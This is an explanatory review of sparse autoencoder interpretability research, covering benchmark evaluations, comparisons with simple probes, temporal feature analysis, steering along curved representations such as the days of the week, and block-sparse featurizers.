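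The team trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features each. The SAEs covered seven designs: ReLU (the original), TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka. Most of these differ in how they keep the number of active features low. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to rebuild the activation several times, first with a small group of its features and then with larger groups that each include the previous one.

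Matryoshka SAEs produced the clearest disagreement between proxy metrics and the other tests. They recovered less of the loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active features, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

Absorption may explain why. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" feature can use one fewer active feature by switching "mammal" off for pigs. The sparsity penalty encourages this, leaving a "mammal" feature that arbitrarily misses some mammals. In a Matryoshka SAE, the small first group has to work without the more specific features, which encourages its general features to stay active in all the cases they should cover. In larger SAEs, the additional features improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for all designs. They made absorption and SCR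 worse for most designs, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think absorption also explains these results.

The advantage often disappeared when more than 200 features were active. On SCR, it did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts weakly. The paper also notes that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. SAEBench was built to compare SAEs with each other, so the SAE that scores best might still not be worth using.

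### Losing to simple classifiers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and tested whether SAE features help to train probes when data is scarce, classes are unbalanced, some labels are wrong, or test examples differ from the training examples. In these conditions, a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts might be expected to do better than one that uses every number in the activation.

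For scarce and unbalanced data, they chose the best of several standard methods on validation data, then repeated the selection with SAE probes as an extra option. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement. For wrong labels and changed test examples, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average. One SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

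Several promising results disappeared when the team compared SAE probes with stronger baselines. SAE probes that pooled information from all the tokens in a text beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, the researchers admit they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs".

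Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEBench's own SAEs and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This undermines the case for SAEs as classifiers of known concepts, but not the benchmark, whose main argument was that better reconstruction need not bring better results on other measures. They present their paper as one rigorous data point and not "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm".

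At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 on a safety task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks, with an AUC above 0.999. Probes on several SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did less well on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had expected. Partly because of this, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though they praised Matryoshka SAEs as a sign of progress.

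SAEs did help them find a flaw in their data. By inspecting features, they noticed that only their harmless examples contained questions, which any probe could have exploited. Correcting this also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Marks, who had worked with Rager on all three SAE evaluation papers, disputed the interpretation in an exchange with the DeepMind researchers, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an SAE has found the right concepts. The DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs, and that the decision also rested on other failures.

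Marks has the stronger argument about what the experiment proves, but the ordinary probe is still the better choice for anyone who needs to detect harmful requests. Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in removing an unwanted cue when no labelled data can isolate it, as SHIFT does. But simply deleting gendered words worked well on the biographies, so he now considers that task easier than expected and is less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. SCR has the same weakness because half of its test uses those biographies.

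### How far to trust a feature's description

Automated interpretability scores are a popular way to compare SAEs because they don't require labelled concepts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues examined how much the scores depend on arbitrary choices: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for all four scoring methods and both language models tested. With one method on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

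SAEBench's score is a form of detection, in which a language model has to pick out the passages that activate a feature. Detection was the most stable of the four methods, but its scores for individual features were still unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor, its reliability on Pythia-160M was 0.18 across random draws and 0.15 across collections of text. Some features may really behave differently in different kinds of text, but that can't explain the low reliability across random draws.

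Average scores were much steadier. This partly protects SAEBench, which averages over 1,000 features and uses the same procedure for every SAE. Comparisons between papers that use different procedures are most at risk, as is any work that picks out the "most interpretable" individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues say their findings don't settle whether SAEs are useful.

A stable description of a feature can also be wrong. Researchers tested features that were supposed to represent reasoning, across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets. Inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45–90% of the candidates. The researchers then used a language model to find counterexamples for the rest, including text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. These results are evidence against the labels people attach to features, but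 an SAE may still have correctly found a cue that usually accompanies reasoning. SAEBench's automated test would probably miss many such labeling errors, because it compares passages that activate a feature with random passages rather than near misses.

### An audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard" for evaluating SAEs. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, also argues that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, the two tests that Rager and Karvonen developed.

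Chanin first ran the tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. TPP with 50 features removed gave an average score of 0.094, and the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Most published differences between similar SAEs would be too small to distinguish from that much noise.

Next, Chanin tested SAEs at many points during their training. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their results broke down at 500, more features than a person could inspect. But SCR also fell for two of four SAEs with only 10 features removed, well within the range they recommended.

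The third check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, since a language model's true features are unknown. Chanin scored 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features. With 10 features removed, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. TPP scores at the same setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter, but it is hard to defend a test on which a perfect SAE scores lower than imperfect ones.

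In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) similarly tested SAEs against a known set of true features and found that they recovered only 9% of them. According to Chanin, they also found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. This is a tougher comparison than the untrained chess model, because here the language model is trained and only the dictionary is random. Training therefore improved the SAEs little on these measures, and the measures can't show that an SAE has found the model's real features.

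The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a newer version of sparse probing, which SAEBench adopted after publication. It uses 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled to question whether SAEs were useful, while the original version used five. Even this test had trouble detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 measures could be used to distinguish the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction scores are the steadiest available, but the lookup table shows that they are not necessarily meaningful.

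The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of the five evaluations they won were SCR and TPP. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, so their lead there is unaffected, and RAVEL's overall score was among the more reliable ones. They still look like an improvement on older designs, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than SAEBench first suggested.

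## Representations that change over time and follow curves

A low score on an SAE benchmark can mean that the SAE is badly trained or that its design rests on wrong assumptions about the model. From late 2025, around the time he joined Goodfire, Rager worked mostly on the second possibility. His papers from this period question the assumptions that each token can be analysed separately and that each concept has its own direction.

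### One token at a time

Researchers train SAEs on running text, but the training objective sums a separate loss for each token, made up of the reconstruction error and a penalty on active features. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) works out what this implies about language. Rager shares first authorship with Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Sai Sumedh Hindupur.

They treat the penalty as a prior, meaning a set of probabilities assumed before seeing any data. If z is the list of feature strengths at one token and R(z) is its penalty, the matching prior probability is proportional to exp(−λR(z)), where λ is the penalty's weight. Adding penalties is the same as multiplying these probabilities:

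P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Events whose probabilities multiply like this are independent, as coin tosses are. The objective therefore assumes that the features active at one token don't help predict those active at the next. It also assumes that a model needs about as many features at the start of a text as at the end.

Activations in two language models fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions they occupied rose steadily with position in the text, while it stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics don't change over time. Activations were also strongly related to earlier ones, with combinations of the previous 500 tokens' activations accounting for up to 80% of the variance at a given token.

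A prior is a starting preference that data can override, so an ordinary SAE can still learn a feature that stays active for a whole paragraph. But its training doesn't favour such features, and if only a fixed number of features can be active at once, background information has to compete with details of the current word.

### Separating context from news

Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, divides each activation into two parts:

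xₜ = D·pₜ + D·nₜ + ε

D is a learned dictionary of directions, pₜ holds the feature strengths predictable from context, nₜ holds the new ones, and ε is the error. An attention layer computes pₜ as a weighted average over earlier tokens, and an SAE then computes nₜ from what remains. Only nₜ has to be sparse, so the method assumes independence for the new information but not for the whole activation. "Predictable" is a slight overstatement, because the attention layer uses the current activation to choose its weights. pₜ therefore holds what can be rebuilt from context, which is easier than forecasting.

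The team trained TFA and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. On web text, TFA explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best SAE. To see what each method picked up, they split the activations into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, and measured how similar each half was to the features, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Features | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
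|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| TFA, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

They then had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear breaks between events. In TFA's predictable part, tokens from the same event were much more alike than tokens from different events. In the SAEs and in TFA's new part, similarity was generally low even within an event.

Some of this follows from the design, because a weighted average over earlier tokens tends to change slowly whatever the story is about, and tokens in the same event are closer together in the text. A running average of recent activations would have been a tougher comparison than an SAE. The similarity maps are more informative because they show blocks that line up with events and with smaller events within them, which slow change alone wouldn't produce.

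The grammar test used 50 "garden path" sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, and 50 unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The team measured how similar the features for the verb were to those for the subject and the object. TFA's predictable part gave almost the same results for both kinds of sentence, while the results from the SAEs and TFA's new part varied a lot.

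The abstract says that TFA can "correctly parse garden path sentences", which is more than this test shows. A language model reads from left to right, so its representation of "man" can't reflect "the boat", which comes later. Stable similarities fit the paper's interpretation that the model keeps both readings open, but features insensitive to the ambiguity would be stable too. The better evidence for parsing comes from individual sentences, where clustering TFA's predictable features grouped the words by the correct reading, while clustering SAE features grouped them by the misleading one.

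There is little evidence yet that changing these features changes what a model does. The only test of this used a prompt that was a random walk around a network of nine unrelated words, and the team swapped the current word's representation for another's. Doing this using TFA's predictable part changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words. It did not work with the other methods.

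TFA can also be difficult to train. In Llama models, the new part often took over and left the predictable part useless until the team changed the SAE design. Training worked best in middle layers and did not produce the same split in a late layer. Lubana and colleagues present TFA as an example of what a better method could look like. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps a single set of sparse features and learns how long each tends to stay active. These features scored higher on automated interpretability than those in TFA's new part in both models tested.

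### Days of the week on a loop

The second assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation is a sum of directions, one for each concept present, and that the distance along a direction shows how strongly the concept applies. Both SAEs and ordinary steering, which pushes activations along a straight line, rely on this assumption.

The days of the week form a cycle, so a straight line can't place every day next to both of its neighbors. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* explains that "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" in text more often than with other days, and that models trained on that text reproduce the cycle. Earlier researchers had found the days arranged in a loop in models' activations. Wurgaft and colleagues, including Rager, asked whether the loop affects models' output.

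They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages in calendar order.

They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs also form a loop. Before fitting this curve, they took the square root of each probability, which makes the straight-line distance between the results proportional to Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

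Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. The gap was widest for people's ages, with a correlation of 0.999 along the curves and 0.36 for straight-line distances. The correlations along the curves are less impressive than they look, because two curves that pass through the same values in the same order will agree fairly well unless their spacing is very different.

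The steering experiments are a stronger test. To move the model from one answer to another, ordinary steering mixes the two average activations h₀ and h₁:

h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

Here t runs from 0 to 1. Manifold steering instead mixes their positions on the curve, u₀ and u₁, and uses the fitted function s to turn the result back into an activation:

h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, Monday might be at position 0 and Thursday at position 3. The midpoint between them along the curve would be position 1.5, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 22% of the radius from the circle's centre and not close to any day.

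The team replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along both paths, for every pair of days. On the curved path, probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some of the tasks unrelated words became more likely than any answer of the right type. The team also measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curved path (manifold steering) and 0.93 on the straight path. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. Averaged over four tasks, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight path as on the curved one.

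They then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their own curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve, because the search targeted the outputs, not the shape of the activations.

The practical benefit is narrower, because following the curve helps only when the intermediate values matter. The curved and straight paths start and end at the same activations, so someone who only wants to turn "Monday" into "Thursday" gains nothing from the curve. The team also trained a small video model of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while straight steering blurred it and then made it jump.

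Manifold steering also requires a concept's possible values, their order, and example prompts for each value before the curve can be fitted. These are easy to list for weekdays, but nobody has a similar list for refusal or sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users), which Wurgaft and colleagues name as untested cases. In all their language experiments, they looked only at a single next token, not at longer answers.

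### How SAEs represent a curve

SAEs don't need labelled values, so they might find curves that nobody has thought to look for. Bhalla and colleagues, with Rager as third author, examined this possibility. They model an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. The researchers don't claim that real models fit this description exactly, and in a footnote they describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

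The paper distinguishes three ways for an SAE to represent such a shape. A circle lies in a plane, so in principle two directions can describe every point on it, as two coordinates do on a map.

| Arrangement | How features cover the shape | Which features fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | One small group, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans, is active everywhere on it | All of them |
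| Shattering | Each feature covers its own region, with little overlap | Almost none |
| Dilution | Many features cover overlapping regions, with several active at each point | Some pairs, while others exclude each other |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which features cover a shape piece by piece. An SAE that tiles the days of the week might have one feature for Monday, or several that overlap around the weekend. It can reconstruct the activations accurately either way, so its reconstruction score won't show that the days form a loop.

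To test this, the team built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with between 3 and 25 active features and checked how well a small group of features could rebuild each shape. Compact capture was best at about four active features. With fewer, the SAE scattered each shape across unrelated groups, and with many more, dilution set in.

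The team trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B, examined concepts such as temperature, colour, age and year, and found dilution there too. Rebuilding a shape took far more features than the shape had dimensions. Some year features responded to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. In another example, from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" covers one end of the temperature scale and a feature for extreme heat covers the other.

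### Putting the pieces back together

If several features cover one shape, the way they fire should show that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore recorded only whether each feature was on or off, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Each s is +1 if a feature is on and −1 if it is off. hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is on overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j once the model has accounted for the rest. It is positive if they tend to be on together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

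The method groups features with strong positive or negative links, because features for neighbouring parts of a shattered curve may never be active together. The team then looked at the activations in the space that each group spans, where the full shape should become visible. This recovered every type of shape in the artificial data, even from SAEs that had not captured them compactly.

In Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, though none of these concepts had been specified in advance. It also found a previously unidentified group for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. But the team compared the Ising model with other ways of grouping features on only three concepts, with three features each. A simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, separated the groups about as cleanly.

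Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several things blur the pattern. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried similar methods on SAEs trained on vision models "without great success". The new group in Llama is therefore a promising example, but it doesn't show that the method works reliably.

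### How much tiling explains

According to the paper, tiling accounts for three familiar complaints about SAEs: retraining one gives different features, steering with a single feature works poorly, and feature descriptions can mislead. When Goodfire announced the work on 21 May 2026, Rager shared the post and commented, "The 'tiling' perspective explains a lot of the common problems with SAEs".

The evidence is best for unstable features. The same circle can be divided in many equally good ways, so two SAEs may agree about the circle but not about individual features. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their directions matched poorly, as did their activity on random text, but their activity matched well on inputs from a particular shape. The comparison covers only shapes the team already knew about, so it can't show how much of the instability elsewhere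 has the same cause.

The argument about steering is that one feature points along a small part of a curve, so pushing activations far in that direction moves them off the curve. The weekday results make this plausible, but those experiments moved between average activations and did not use SAE features, so they don't test whether steering with a group of features would fix the problem. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that steering is unreliable because its effect depends on the particular input. It keeps concepts as straight directions and drops only the assumption that they are at right angles to each other.

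The argument about labels is intuitive, since "cold weather" describes a temperature scale poorly. The paper supports the argument with examples but does not measure whether descriptions of groups are more accurate than descriptions of single features.

Other problems, such as absorption, don't require curves. A "mammal" feature can stay off for pigs even if both concepts are straight directions. SAEs also lost to simple classifiers, often on yes-or-no questions, and it isn't obvious that curves caused those losses. The team chose the concepts in the Llama experiments because they vary continuously. Tiling is a convincing account of how SAEs handle such concepts, but Rager's "a lot" remains a hypothesis about the rest.

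### Features with more than one dimension

A more direct solution is to build the groups into the tool. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, with Rager as one of 25 authors, introduced block-sparse featurizers, which switch small blocks of directions on and off together. The method limits the number of active blocks but lets an activation take any position within a block, so one block can represent a whole loop. On artificial data with known shapes, single blocks explained 93–97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, against about 53% for a single feature of an ordinary SAE. The team's other tests were on vision models, so the method's value for language is still unclear. In later tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram on their own artificial data, blocks did better than SAE features (0.77 against 0.36), but some shapes still split, usually across two blocks, even when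 there were as many blocks as shapes. Making overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, also found that grouping alone doesn't gather a concept into one block. They improved the results by training with labelled objects in images, but this gives up some of the advantage of finding concepts nobody has labelled.
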